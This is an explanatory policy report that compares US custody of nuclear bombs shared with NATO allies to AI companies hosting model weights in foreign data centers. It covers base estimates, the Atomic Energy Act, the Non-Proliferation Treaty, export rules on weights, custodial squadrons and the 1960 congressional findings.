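# NATO nuclear custody as a precedent for AI model weights hosted abroad

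## What nuclear sharing is, and what it means to host AI weights abroad

Nuclear sharing is an arrangement in which a non-nuclear ally stores another state's nuclear weapons or provides aircraft to deliver them in war. The main example is in NATO, the military alliance of North American and European states. The United States keeps about 100 nuclear bombs at air bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. The air forces of all these countries except Turkey have a standing role in dropping them. American troops control the bombs in peacetime, and nobody may use them in war unless the US president authorises it.

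American AI companies have a similar problem. An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called model weights. Companies already run models in data centers outside the United States, which requires putting a copy of the file on machines in another country. The United States has spent some seventy years working out how to keep control of nuclear weapons it stations in other countries. How much of that experience helps with model weights is an open question that few people have studied closely.

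### Sharing and basing

Nuclear sharing, as Kristensen, Korda and colleagues use the term in *Nuclear weapons sharing, 2023*, means that a non-nuclear country operates specially equipped launchers that could carry a nuclear state's weapons in wartime. They call it a common misconception that one country simply hands its weapons, or the authority to launch them, to another. Within NATO today, the launchers are dual-capable aircraft, which can carry either conventional or nuclear bombs. According to NATO, allies contribute the aircraft voluntarily while the United States keeps "absolute control and custody" of the bombs. Custody means responsibility for holding an item and controlling access to it, as distinct from authority to order its use. For example, a sergeant who guards a bomb vault helps keep custody of the bombs but has no say over their use.

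Nuclear sharing is different from simply basing weapons abroad, and Italy has both arrangements. At Aviano, Italy provides the base, and American crews would fly the bombs in American F-16s. At Ghedi, Italian crews would fly them in Italian jets. The war plan requires an American to hand a nuclear bomb to a foreign air force only at bases like Ghedi. Incirlik in Turkey fits neither pattern well. Turkey does not let the United States station its bombers there permanently, so in a crisis American aircraft would have to fly in to collect the bombs, or the U.S. Air Force would have to ship them out.

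The 2023 survey by Kristensen and colleagues gives these estimates for each base:

| Base | Host country | Estimated bombs | Whose aircraft would deliver them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleine Brogel | Belgium | 10–15 | Belgian |
| Volkel | Netherlands | 10–15 | Dutch |
| Büchel | Germany | 10–15 | German |
| Ghedi | Italy | 10–15 | Italian |
| Aviano | Italy | 20–30 | American |
| Incirlik | Turkey | 20–30 | American, not stationed there |

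On these figures, about half the bombs are intended for delivery by allied aircraft and half by American aircraft. The total is small by historical standards. The United States had more than 7,000 nuclear weapons in Europe in 1971, around 480 in 2000 and around 180 in 2007.

The latest estimates have barely changed. In *United States nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) still count about 100 bombs at the same six bases, based on budget papers, satellite images and private conversations with officials. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that there were 100 to 120 bombs at six or seven bases in five or six countries in January 2026. The uncertainty in the base and country counts comes entirely from RAF Lakenheath, a British base in eastern England that an American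 fighter wing uses.

It is unclear whether Lakenheath now stores bombs. The United States withdrew its weapons from there in about 2007. In July 2025 Air Force transport planes made flights that many observers took for a nuclear delivery, and the Substack writer walberque treats the matter as settled in *Yes, US nuclear weapons have returned to RAF Lakenheath*. But satellite images published in November 2026 in *NATO Nuclear Posture Moving North* (McDowall and Kristensen, 2026) show contractors still working on a security fence around 22 aircraft shelters, each with a vault. The Air Force had told Congress that the base could not take on the nuclear mission without such measures, and it scheduled completion for October 2029. McDowall and Kristensen question why it would deliver the bombs before then. Both sides have only indirect evidence, one from flight patterns and the other from an inference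 based on the Air Force's own rules. If the bombs did arrive, Kristensen and colleagues would put the European total at about 120.

Any American nuclear weapons at Lakenheath would be an example of basing rather than sharing, since American crews would fly the aircraft. Britain does plan to join the sharing mission in the 2030s, with 12 F-35A jets at another base, RAF Marham. Unusually for a country joining the mission, it has nuclear weapons of its own. Russia has set up a similar arrangement with Belarus, where it has supplied launchers and built support facilities. In *The changing nuclear landscape in Europe*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) think that Russia would keep control of the warheads, though they could not establish whether any have arrived.

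### From the vault to the aircraft

The US Air Force flies its nuclear bombs to Europe in the C-17, the only transport aircraft it may use to move nuclear weapons. The current type is the B61-12, a guided gravity bomb with a yield of up to about 50 kilotons. By January 2025 it had replaced all older versions in Europe. Crews lower each bomb on a lift into a vault beneath the floor of a hardened aircraft shelter, which also houses a plane that could carry it. Each vault holds up to four bombs.

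While an American nuclear bomb is stored on an allied base, an American custodial unit guards and maintains it. A permissive action link (PAL) inside the weapon prevents anyone from arming it without the correct code. So far, every bomb that has left these bases has gone back to the United States.

In a war, the next step would be release, in which the supplier decides to let the weapon be used and then transfers codes and custody. According to a 2022 NATO factsheet quoted by Kristensen and colleagues, this requires political approval from the Nuclear Planning Group, where every ally except France has a seat, and authorisation from the US president and the British prime minister. The American unit would then, on orders, pass custody of the bomb to the host country's air force, whose crew would load it and take off. Until custody passes, the allied pilots have an aircraft and the training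 but no weapon. NATO rehearses its part each autumn, without live bombs, in an exercise called Steadfast Noon. The 2025 exercise involved 71 aircraft and 14 countries.

### Model weights, and why companies run them abroad

Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Training adjusts these numbers through a long and very expensive computation. Running the model, called inference, uses the finished numbers to compute an answer to each new question and costs very little by comparison.

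That gap in cost makes the file worth stealing. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating the most advanced or "frontier" AI, gives the usual reason for guarding it, which is that someone who takes the weights can use the model's capabilities at a fraction of the training cost and can get round its protections. A company that serves a model from its own machines can refuse requests, look out for abuse and close accounts, but these measures don't restrict someone who runs the file elsewhere. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a research institute, therefore counts frontier weights, along with chips and large computing clusters, among the items that Washington could place under export controls.

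Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) gives mostly commercial reasons for hosting model weights abroad. Running inference close to users reduces delay. In the United States, a grid connection can take years, and some counties have stopped approving data centers. Other governments offer cheap energy, fast permits and subsidies, and the Gulf states also provide capital. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to build frontier AI data centers there.

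Foreign governments have their own reasons to want the servers nearby. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, advises the United States to take these wishes seriously, but argues that governments should want service that continues through a crisis, wherever the servers are. It also notes that many foreign markets now favour open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, partly because customers can host them themselves.

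A supplier can keep a model's weights in the United States and give a customer abroad access through an API, an interface that lets the customer's software send inputs to the model and receive its outputs. Only those inputs and outputs cross the border, so if the supplier ends the service, the customer keeps past outputs but cannot generate new ones. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for a joint AI project among allied states, describes both this option and a second one, in which the model is transferred to a licensed company or public agency in each participating country that would then offer its own API. The transfer is conditional on a "sufficiently secure information system", and most of the difficulty lies in meeting that condition.

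In a common commercial arrangement between these two options, an American company runs its own model on servers it controls in a foreign data center. Brookings expects the risk to depend heavily on whether an American or a foreign cloud company operates the site. These arrangements roughly match the nuclear cases. An API served from Virginia is like protection by missiles kept on American soil. Weights on American-run servers abroad are like the bombs at Aviano, and weights on servers run by a local company are closer to those at Kleine Brogel. NATO has no counterpart to handing over the file permanently.

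The analogy between nuclear sharing and hosted weights is weakest in the Kleine Brogel case. A bomb is kept locked up, and the Belgian air force can't use it until it is released. Hosted weights are useful only while they are running, so the operator needs them in working order all day. Any safeguard that depends on keeping the item out of use will therefore work poorly for weights.

The host and the supplier also want different things from the arrangement. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) distinguishes depending on a service that foreigners operate from possessing weights that a state can run under its own control. It advises governments to plan for a cut-off by keeping weights they have lawfully obtained and the capacity to run them. But a supplier of closed models wants to prevent a host from continuing to run them after the supplier has told it to stop.

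### Four ways to lose control

The Air Force wrote in its budget request for Lakenheath that it had to protect the weapons from "unauthorized access, theft, damage, sabotage, or unauthorized use". Sorting such dangers by who would carry them out is useful because a measure that stops one actor may not stop another. Four types of actor threaten both bombs and weights.

A **rogue individual** could be a guard or technician at an air base, or a system administrator at a data center, who acts for private reasons. Brookings includes insiders among the threats to overseas AI sites. A lone insider is probably more dangerous to weights than to bombs. Someone who wanted to set off a bomb would have to get into the vault, defeat the lock and find a means of delivery, while an administrator may need only the right permissions and a way to get the file out.

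**Unauthorised use by the host's forces or staff** was a real weakness of the early nuclear arrangements. In 1960 a committee of Congress found that American control over weapons in Europe was in many cases more theoretical than real. Some allies could have launched weapons on their own, especially those already loaded on aircraft kept ready for quick take-off. The findings led President Kennedy to halt deployments to NATO allies for a time, as Kristensen and colleagues recount, and prompted the development of permissive action links (PALs). The equivalent for AI is a foreign operator whose staff run the model for purposes the supplier has forbidden, which they can do without moving the weights.

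**Seizure by the host government.** American officials reviewed plans for an emergency evacuation of the bombs at Incirlik, according to a 2019 *New York Times* report. A host government can seize model weights by force, but it can also use the law. Brookings points out that states may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change how they operate, and that even close allies' rules do not always suit American interests. A host can also steal weights secretly. The Carnegie Endowment warns that physical access would make this easier for a "semifriendly" host, and gives the Emirates and Saudi Arabia as examples.

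**Theft by a third state** is arguably the most remote of the four dangers for bombs, since the thief would have to carry a heavy object past armed guards and its absence would be obvious. For weights it may be the most pressing, because a foreign intelligence service can copy them without removing the original, and the supplier may never find out. The service's easiest way in may well be an insider, so in practice the dangers overlap.

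Brookings adds two risks: the leverage a host gains once American companies depend on its sites, and physical attack, such as the Iranian drone strikes that damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East in March 2026. Both can do great harm, but neither by itself gives anyone else a working model.

### Who has drawn the comparison

Many works compare AI with nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 that look for lessons in nuclear history and groups them under the early governance of a new technology, security strategy, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. The usual models are the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the failed American plan of 1946 for international control, and the review has no heading for nuclear sharing.

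The direct comparison between American custody of bombs on allied bases and a supplier's custody of weights in a foreign data center remains mostly undeveloped, though a few writers have come near it. Ding, in a 2024 study that Hatz discusses, examined how the United States helped the Soviet Union, Russia and China with nuclear safety technology. He found that the more complex devices required close technical cooperation and a good deal of trust, since each side risked exposing secrets, and he applied this finding to "Permissive Action Links for AI". Specialists in compute governance, the control of AI through the chips it needs, have also cited PALs as a precedent. They propose, speculatively by their own account, chips that would begin a large training run only after several parties had approved it with cryptographic signatures. This proposal concerns who may start to build a model and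 barely covers finished models on foreign soil. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* does discuss finished models abroad, but it draws its nuclear parallel with Eisenhower's proposed international bank of fissile material.

Hatz collects objections to the wider analogy between AI and nuclear weapons. Critics say that AI is a general-purpose technology while nuclear weapons are a narrow military one, that private companies play a large part in developing AI, and that AI is digital and hard to detect. The first objection is somewhat weaker for weights hosted abroad, because the difficulty of keeping control of something on another country's territory does not depend much on how many uses it has. The second is stronger, since an AI company has no troops to guard the weights. The third applies in full, because a thief can copy weights without removing the original,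 whereas a stolen bomb would be missing from its vault. Hatz would not count this difference against making the comparison, since she thinks that learning a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is an important lesson.

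## Ownership and control in law

An American nuclear bomb in a Belgian vault is still US property, and US law forbids the Belgian government to possess it. The rules that keep it under US ownership and control come from a US statute, agreements with each host country, and a treaty that almost every state has joined. In January 2025, the US government issued the only export rule so far to cover model weights specifically. It decided that May not to enforce the rule and repealed it in November 2026.

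### The Atomic Energy Act

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put nuclear weapons under a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and only the president could transfer them to the armed forces. The Department of Defense's formerly secret *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) describes more than a decade of dispute over custody. Officers argued that troops could not rely on a weapon in war unless they had handled and repaired it in peacetime. The director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory thought the bombs were too complicated for the military to maintain. The Defense Department did not get full custody of the weapons at its own storage sites until 1959.

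Congress rewrote the Act in 1954 and widened it again in 1958, after the Soviet launch of Sputnik, so that the United States could cooperate with allies. Four provisions of the amended Act control what may go abroad:

- Section 92 prohibits any person, including a foreign government, from possessing an American atomic weapon.
- Section 91c lets the president authorise transfers of certain parts and materials to allies.
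- Section 144 covers the sharing of secret nuclear information, such as what allied crews need for training.
- Section 123 requires the government to submit cooperation agreements to Congress before they take effect. The 1958 amendments lengthened the wait from 30 days to 60 and let the two houses block an agreement by resolution.

People disagreed about the meaning of "possess" almost at once. The Act uses the words "control", "use", "possession" and "transfer", but not "custody". According to the Defense Department's history, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles seems to have introduced that term in December 1957, when he offered NATO warheads that would stay "under U.S. custody". NATO's military headquarters took this to mean enough American control that no one could get a weapon without authorisation except by force, but it did not specify how much force.

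Some members of Congress thought the new word allowed things that the law did not. Senator Clinton Anderson, chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, believed that loading an American bomb onto an allied aircraft already created joint custody, and that Congress would have to amend section 92 to permit it. Representative Chet Holifield thought the United States lost custody once the aircraft took off. The Defense and State Departments argued instead that an American custodian who could stop a launch still possessed the weapon, and that the president had constitutional authority to let armed allied aircraft take off when an attack was imminent. In 1960 the committee inspected the bases and found custody on some of them close to fictional, which strengthened the critics' case.

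Everyone in the argument over NATO nuclear custody accepted that the United States owned the bombs. They disagreed about how close an allied crew could come to a weapon before the crew possessed it, and ownership does not settle that question.

### Three layers of agreement

The United States also needs the consent of each host country. Kristensen and colleagues describe three agreements that run in parallel, and the Defense Department's history adds detail on what they contain:

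| Agreement | Parties | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic cooperation agreement | The two governments, after review by Congress | Exchange of secret nuclear information and some equipment |
| Atomic stockpile agreement | The two governments | Bringing in, storing, guarding and releasing the weapons, and sharing the cost |
| Service-level agreement | The two countries' armed services | Detailed procedures, maintenance, transport, housing and each side's duties |

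Cooperation agreements are the easiest to study because Congress published them. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Agreement for Cooperation for Mutual Defense Purposes with the Republic of France* (1961) contains the agreement with France, which closely follows earlier ones with West Germany, the Netherlands, Turkey, Greece and Italy. The agreement let the United States give France information for defence planning and training, along with some non-nuclear parts of atomic weapons systems. It ruled out any transfer of the weapons themselves, their non-nuclear parts or nuclear material for them. American officials also told the president that no part could go to France if it would contribute significantly to France's ability to design or build a weapon.

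France had to keep its security standards at least as strict as they were when the agreement began, and it could not pass the information to unauthorised people. These duties would last until both governments agreed to end them, even if the alliance and the cooperation ended first. The drafters made the duties outlast the cooperation because a government can't take back information as it can a bomb. Since a host can copy weights, this clause is probably a better model for them than any of the rules for the bombs themselves.

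The Defense Department's history distinguishes stockpile agreements, which cover weapons meant for the host's own forces, from storage agreements, which cover weapons for American forces on the host's soil. On those definitions, the bombs at Ghedi fall under a stockpile agreement and those at Aviano under a storage agreement. The contents of the service-level agreements are highly classified, but Kristensen and colleagues give some of their code names: Stone Ax for Italy, Pine Cone for Belgium, Toy Chest for the Netherlands and Toolchest for Germany.

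In principle, the United States could deploy weapons for an ally's forces only after all three agreements were in place and the president had approved the deployment. Practice was looser. In 1947 the heads of the American and British air forces arranged the first storage sites in Britain orally, and Winston Churchill later gave his approval the same way. In 1960 congressional investigators found stockpile agreements with allies that had no cooperation agreement. Officials treated a cooperation agreement as a condition of operational readiness only for fighter-bombers, and then only for the last two weeks of training. Congress could review the cooperation agreement, but it mattered least of the three in practice. The committee wanted the basic rules on custody moved out of arrangements between armed services and into agreements between governments.

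President Kennedy tightened the process in 1962 with a directive that required the Defense Department to get his approval in principle before it gave an ally secret information, delivery vehicles or weapons. The reason given in the directive was that once the United States had started one part of a programme with an ally, it found it difficult not to complete the rest.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

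Under NATO's nuclear-sharing plans, a Belgian or Dutch crew would take off with an American bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, seems at first sight to forbid this. Article I prohibits nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, directly or indirectly, and Article II prohibits non-nuclear states from receiving them.

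The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the two articles together with NATO's arrangements in mind. As Kristensen and colleagues recount, the two governments exchanged letters and statements through 1965 and 1966 to work out what each could accept. The Soviet Union's main demand was that West Germany get no control over nuclear weapons. In 1966 it made clear that it did not object to NATO "software", meaning consultation, planning and training. In return, the United States promised never to give up its veto over the launch of its own weapons. The agreed wording forbids the transfer of weapons or of control, but does not mention weapons that a nuclear state stations abroad and continues to control.

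In 1968 the State Department gave the Senate its written answers to allies' questions about the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The answers covered the moment of release, when an ally would take the bomb. The department's position was that deploying nuclear weapons on allied territory involved no transfer unless and until there was a decision to go to war, at which point the treaty "would no longer be controlling".

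Critics of nuclear sharing argue that it breaches the treaty, and Russia has repeatedly accused the United States and its allies over the past decade of violating both articles. Critics say that the allies train crews and fit out aircraft in peacetime for the transfer that the treaty prohibits, and that neither article makes an exception for war. Defenders usually reply that no transfer has taken place, because American troops hold the bombs and only the president can release them, and that Moscow knew about the arrangements when it helped draft the treaty.

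The reply seems convincing for peacetime. Russia is also badly placed to object, since President Putin in 2023 justified his plans to station nuclear weapons in Belarus by pointing to American practice, and said the plans would not violate Russia's obligations. The wartime argument is weaker because it depends on an American interpretation that isn't in the treaty's text, and most of the states that joined the treaty had no part in the exchange between Washington and Moscow. Under that interpretation, the treaty would also stop forbidding allied possession just when the United States planned to hand over the bombs.

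The host's own law can also restrict its part in the arrangement. In 2008, legal guidelines for German soldiers prohibited them from taking part in the use of nuclear weapons, although Germany had a standing role in delivering them. The 2018 revision reportedly dropped the prohibition.

### The export rule on model weights

No statute controls model weights the way section 92 controls nuclear weapons. The nearest equivalent was an export control in the rule known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Most of the rule concerned advanced chips, but it also controlled the weights of certain advanced closed models, meaning models whose developers do not publish the weights. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the threshold was more than 10^26 computational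 operations in training.

GAO, the audit office of Congress, explains that the rule required licences for exporting these weights, re-exporting them from one foreign country to another, and transferring them within a country. The control on transfers within a country is the most relevant to hosting. If an American company had sent a controlled model to its own servers in Abu Dhabi, that would have been an export. If it had later given the file to an Emirati firm in the same building, it would have needed permission again, unless an exception applied. A customer's ownership also mattered under the rule, and BIS included a warning for cloud companies that helped to train a controlled model for a customer with a foreign parent company.

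Because the control covered only closed weights, a company could have needed a licence to keep its model on guarded servers abroad but not to publish the same file for anyone to download.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced plans to rescind and replace it. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that the under secretary in charge told enforcement officials not to enforce it. The rule formally stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, although many accounts, including Egan's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), describe it as rescinded from May 2025. The law firm Pillsbury points out that this left companies to judge for themselves the risk of ignoring the rule. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it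 two weeks later, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported.

A new rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, including the category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Its new controls cover chips and related software and technology. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. They also need a licence to send the chips anywhere in the world if they know that the chips will go into a data center that provides large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

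In late 2026, US export regulations contain no category for model weights. An American company that wants to run its model in a foreign data center has to check whether the chips may go there and whom the data center will serve. The government has wider powers over exports, which the Commerce Department used in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. But such an order applies to one company at a time and gives other companies no advance rules on what they may place abroad or how well they must guard it.

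### Private ownership

The United States government owns the bombs, makes the law, employs the guards and signs the agreements with host countries. American nuclear law denied custody even to some American military units. In January 1969 the National Guard, whose units belong to the individual states, manned more than half of the active air defence units in the continental United States. According to the Department of Defense history, these units could not have custody of the nuclear warheads for their own missiles because their members were not employees of the Defense Department. A separate custodial detachment at each site controlled access to the plug that armed the warhead.

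Unlike nuclear weapons, model weights belong to a company, which may store them wherever it likes unless a rule forbids it. If a foreign firm runs the data center, a commercial contract must set the terms that a stockpile agreement sets for bombs, and the US government is not a party to that contract. In 1960, a congressional committee complained that the rules on nuclear custody were in agreements between armed services rather than between governments. A contract between two companies is even further removed from any legislature. American forces abroad also have legal rights under status of forces agreements with their hosts, while a company's engineers and its local subsidiary are ordinarily subject to local law.

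A company may also accept more risk than a government would, because it earns money by serving customers abroad and would suffer only part of the harm if a rival state got the model.

The government doesn't have to own the weights to control where they go. An export licence or an agreement between governments can set conditions on the site, the staff and the guards. The American deals with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in May 2025 were a chance to write such terms, although Egan noted two months later that the security measures were still being developed. Private ownership is probably a smaller obstacle than it looks. The larger problem is that no standing export rule now sets conditions for weights.

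### What would count as transferring a model

A bomb is in one place at a time, so it is usually clear who has it. Even so, American officials argued for years over whether a bomb mounted on an allied aircraft was still in American possession. No treaty defines the transfer of an AI model, and the ordinary ways of serving customers abroad would make a definition hard to write.

If an American company runs its model on its own servers in Abu Dhabi, the weights have crossed a border but nobody else controls them. Under the 2025 export rule, this could have required a licence. It would not count as a transfer under a test like the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which depends on whether control has passed to someone else. If the company then gives a local firm's administrators full access to the servers, control has arguably passed even though the weights stay where they are.

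A rule about weights does not cover access through an API, yet API customers can use most of what the model can do. They may also be able to use the model's outputs to train a comparable model with far less computing power, a process called distillation. Egan reports a widespread belief that the Chinese company DeepSeek drew on OpenAI's know-how for its R1 model, through either distillation or informal conversations.

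American regulators have already shifted their focus from who holds a chip to who benefits from it. BIS (2026) says its November rule aligns protections on remote access with the existing controls on physical shipments. A definition for models could likewise cover both possession of the weights and the power to decide who runs them. It would have to exclude ordinary API access, or every foreign subscription would count as a transfer.

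Nuclear history suggests how governments would draft such a definition. The United States and the Soviet Union chose wording that allowed existing deployments to continue. States that already host American models, and the companies that supply them, would presumably press for the same treatment.

### The Atomic Energy Act as a model for AI

Some writers want to borrow from the Atomic Energy Act, mainly its secrecy rules. Under the Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it is created, even by someone outside government using only public sources. Lawyers call this "born secret". Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, treat it as a ready precedent for classifying dangerous AI research. In support, they note that only nine states are confirmed to have nuclear weapons and that there are no widely publicised reports of any other group having one, though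 they acknowledge that secrecy may have contributed only indirectly.

The Act may already apply to some models. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI "Born Secret"?*, start from a 1979 case in which the government sued a magazine, *The Progressive*, over an article that explained how a hydrogen bomb works. A court granted a preliminary injunction even though the writer had used public sources and interviews. Zhang and Henderson reason that weights might themselves be born secret if people could retrieve nuclear design information from them. If a developer can reliably stop a closed model from revealing the information, perhaps only the outputs would be secret. This matters for hosting because the developer's filters work only while the developer controls how the model runs, and a host that took the weights could remove them.

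There are serious objections to copying the Act. Mark and Scher themselves think no agency has the authority to classify AI research and that Congress would have to grant it explicitly. Classification would also restrict speech before publication, which American courts allow only when the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Enforcement would be harder than for nuclear research, since a bomb requires materials that are very hard to obtain, while AI development has much lower physical barriers. Zhang and Henderson doubt whether restricting information is the right approach if ordinary people have models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets, and suggest that governance might focus more on later steps.

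These objections apply mostly to secrecy about research, and less to a rule on where a company may put a finished model. Mark and Scher think the constitutional protection of speech probably covers the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, although they regard the law on software as unsettled. A company also knows where it has installed its model, so a regulator would have a definite fact to check.

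For weights hosted abroad, sections 92 and 123 are more useful than the born-secret doctrine. They prohibit possession by outsiders and require cooperation agreements with named countries to go before Congress. A similar law for weights could forbid placing the most capable models under foreign control except under an agreement that set security standards and gave legislators time to object. The law would need to define control precisely, because the Defense Department's experience with "custody" shows how far practice can drift when the people running a system define the term themselves.

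## American custodial units on foreign bases

US law forbids foreign governments to possess American nuclear weapons, so small US Air Force units called Munitions Support Squadrons guard the bombs at the four foreign bases whose allied crews would drop them. The squadrons live on these bases, which the host countries run, and look after the bombs in vaults beneath the floors of aircraft shelters. They would hand the bombs over only on American orders.

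In 1960 members of Congress found that an earlier version of the custodial system had nearly broken down. At one base, a single American serviceman was guarding the bombs on two allied aircraft that could take off within five minutes. An AI company could also station its own staff beside its servers abroad, but they would help against only some kinds of theft.

### The squadrons and their hosts

The 701st Munitions Support Squadron is at Kleine Brogel in Belgium, the 702nd at Büchel in Germany, the 703rd at Volkel in the Netherlands and the 704th at Ghedi in Italy. Aviano has no such squadron because the American fighter wing there would fly the bombs itself. A squadron normally has 125 to 150 people, according to *United States Air Forces in Europe*, an older reference page. RallyPoint's *701st Munitions Support Squadron, 52nd Munitions Maintenance Group*, which draws on an Air Force fact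 sheet, gives 132 for Kleine Brogel. Dorrance, in *Unique squadron, unique challenges*, counted 140 at Volkel, including guards, personnel clerks, command post staff and a chaplain. If each base holds 10 to 15 bombs, a squadron has roughly ten people for every bomb.

A squadron takes charge of each bomb when it arrives, stores it, services it, accounts for it and hands it over at release. It uses special maintenance trucks to service the bombs, and satellite images show new drive-through buildings for these trucks at Kleine Brogel and Ghedi. The commander of the American wing at Spangdahlem, in western Germany, toured the squadrons at Kleine Brogel and Büchel in August 2025, and Spangdahlem Air Base's *Inside the Strike Mission* (2025) describes their duties in much the same terms.

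The host's air force runs the base and flies the aircraft, and at Kleine Brogel it also provides and maintains the buildings the Americans occupy. American and host forces share guard duty. According to Kristensen and colleagues, the Cold War rule was that Americans had custody of the weapons while the host country was responsible for their security. At Büchel, Americans and Germans have worked in joint teams to prepare aircraft and control access, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The exact division of labour is presumably set out in the classified agreements between the armed services.

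The Americans could hardly manage without the host's forces to defend the outer base. A squadron of 130 includes mechanics and clerks, and its guards work in shifts, so it could not defend a whole air base against a serious attack. Relying on the host is acceptable if the attacker is a terrorist group or a Soviet commando unit, but it is a problem if the threat comes from the host's own forces, since they provide the outer defence.

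The squadron's main safeguard against a rogue member is the two-person rule. At least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone is with a nuclear weapon, and each must know enough about the work to notice if the other does something wrong. The rule is based on the assumption that two people are much less likely to turn rogue together than one is alone, and it doesn't protect against an armed attack by a larger group.

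### The vaults

The underground vaults, each with room for up to four bombs, date from the end of the Cold War. Before then, air forces kept bombs in guarded bunkers on or near the base. Moving a bomb from its bunker and mounting it on an aircraft took several hours and a large team with vehicles. That was too slow for aircraft on alert, so their bombs stayed mounted, which made them much harder to guard. Moving bombs in a crisis also risked alerting the Soviet Union.

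The United States approved a new vault system in 1988, and it was in wide use by 1995. Each vault has a hardened lid and reinforced sides. Cameras, motion detectors and thermal sensors monitor the shelter. A few armourers can raise the vault on its lift and load the aircraft above in minutes. The Air Force could therefore keep a bomb locked up within a few metres of the aircraft.

Kristensen and colleagues count 11 shelters with vaults at each of Kleine Brogel, Volkel and Büchel. Each base's vaults could hold 44 bombs, far more than they think are there. Ghedi has 22 shelters in two groups of 11. In 2020 a new double fence was built around only one group, which suggests that the other is out of use. The vaults come with the communications equipment and software needed to unlock the weapons. Americans presumably operate the controls, since American custody would mean little if the host's troops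 could open a vault by themselves.

### What Congress found in 1960

In the late 1950s, each American weapon assigned to an ally had to have at least one American custodian with it at all times, even after it had been loaded on an aircraft. Ramey's *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy* notes that Defense Department witnesses also promised Congress in 1958 that Americans would keep the nuclear parts of the weapons separate from the aircraft and missiles that would carry them.

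In January 1960 NATO's supreme commander, the American general Lauris Norstad, ordered the alliance's nuclear strike forces onto Quick Reaction Alert. Under the order, which took effect in July, some allied aircraft would stand ready with complete nuclear weapons attached. According to the Department of Defense history, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy complained that it had learned of the order only after the new procedures were in effect, and should have been told when the order was given or shortly before.

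A group from the committee, led by Representative Chet Holifield, toured Europe that November and December and inspected 15 nuclear sites in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, February 21, among Wohlstetter, Wiesner, Owen, and Stern*, which records a briefing two months later, contains the best surviving description of an alert aircraft. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, described two allied F-84F fighter-bombers with American weapons hanging from them, ready to leave within five minutes. A fence surrounded the aircraft, with four guards outside it and one American serviceman inside. One American officer sat by a telephone in the pilots' ready room. Wiesner thought it clear that the allied pilots could take off if they wanted to, and said that the United States was breaking its own law. Censors have removed the country's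 name from the memorandum.

Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos weapons scientist who travelled with the committee, recalled an allied aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons, with a pilot in the cockpit and an 18-year-old American sentry on the tarmac with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if he tried to leave without permission. Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead. Arms Control Wonk's *Greetings from Los Alamos* repeats an account in which the details are hazy and the aircraft was either German or Turkish, while Gizmodo identifies it as West German. Agnew told the story many years afterwards, but it closely matches the scene Wiesner described within months of the tour.

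The officer by the telephone was also a weak safeguard, because he might not have been able to report a problem in time. Holifield later said that the Americans at one base relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach Norstad's headquarters in Paris. Wiesner mentioned a four-hour communications delay at another site.

The committee sent its secret study to the new Kennedy administration early in 1961. In its appraisal, the State Department's Office of Special Assistant to the Secretary for Atomic Energy Matters (1961) noted the committee's long-standing concern that custody had become "fictional". The study proposed at least two American guards for every weapon in transit, whatever the host provided. It also recommended separate communications and a new way of arming and disarming weapons, which became the permissive action link.

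The study left the choice open. The United States could retake full possession of the weapons, go back to keeping warheads apart from aircraft, or carry on with the fiction. It could also admit to joint possession through a multinational NATO force, or give the weapons to an independent NATO force or to individual allies. Ramey, who worked for the committee, had suggested combining a custodial force drawn from all the NATO countries with an American force large enough to protect the warheads. He thought this would remove any incentive for the leaders of a military coup in the host country to seize the American part of the system. Nobody adopted the idea, but it shows that keeping custody against a host government requires either many more guards or some other kind of protection.

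### Why civilians in Washington did not know

The State Department had been negotiating stockpile agreements with allies without knowing how American troops would guard the weapons. A typical clause, from the agreement with West Germany, made custody an American responsibility and provided that the United States would assign people to it, but did not specify how many or where they would be posted.

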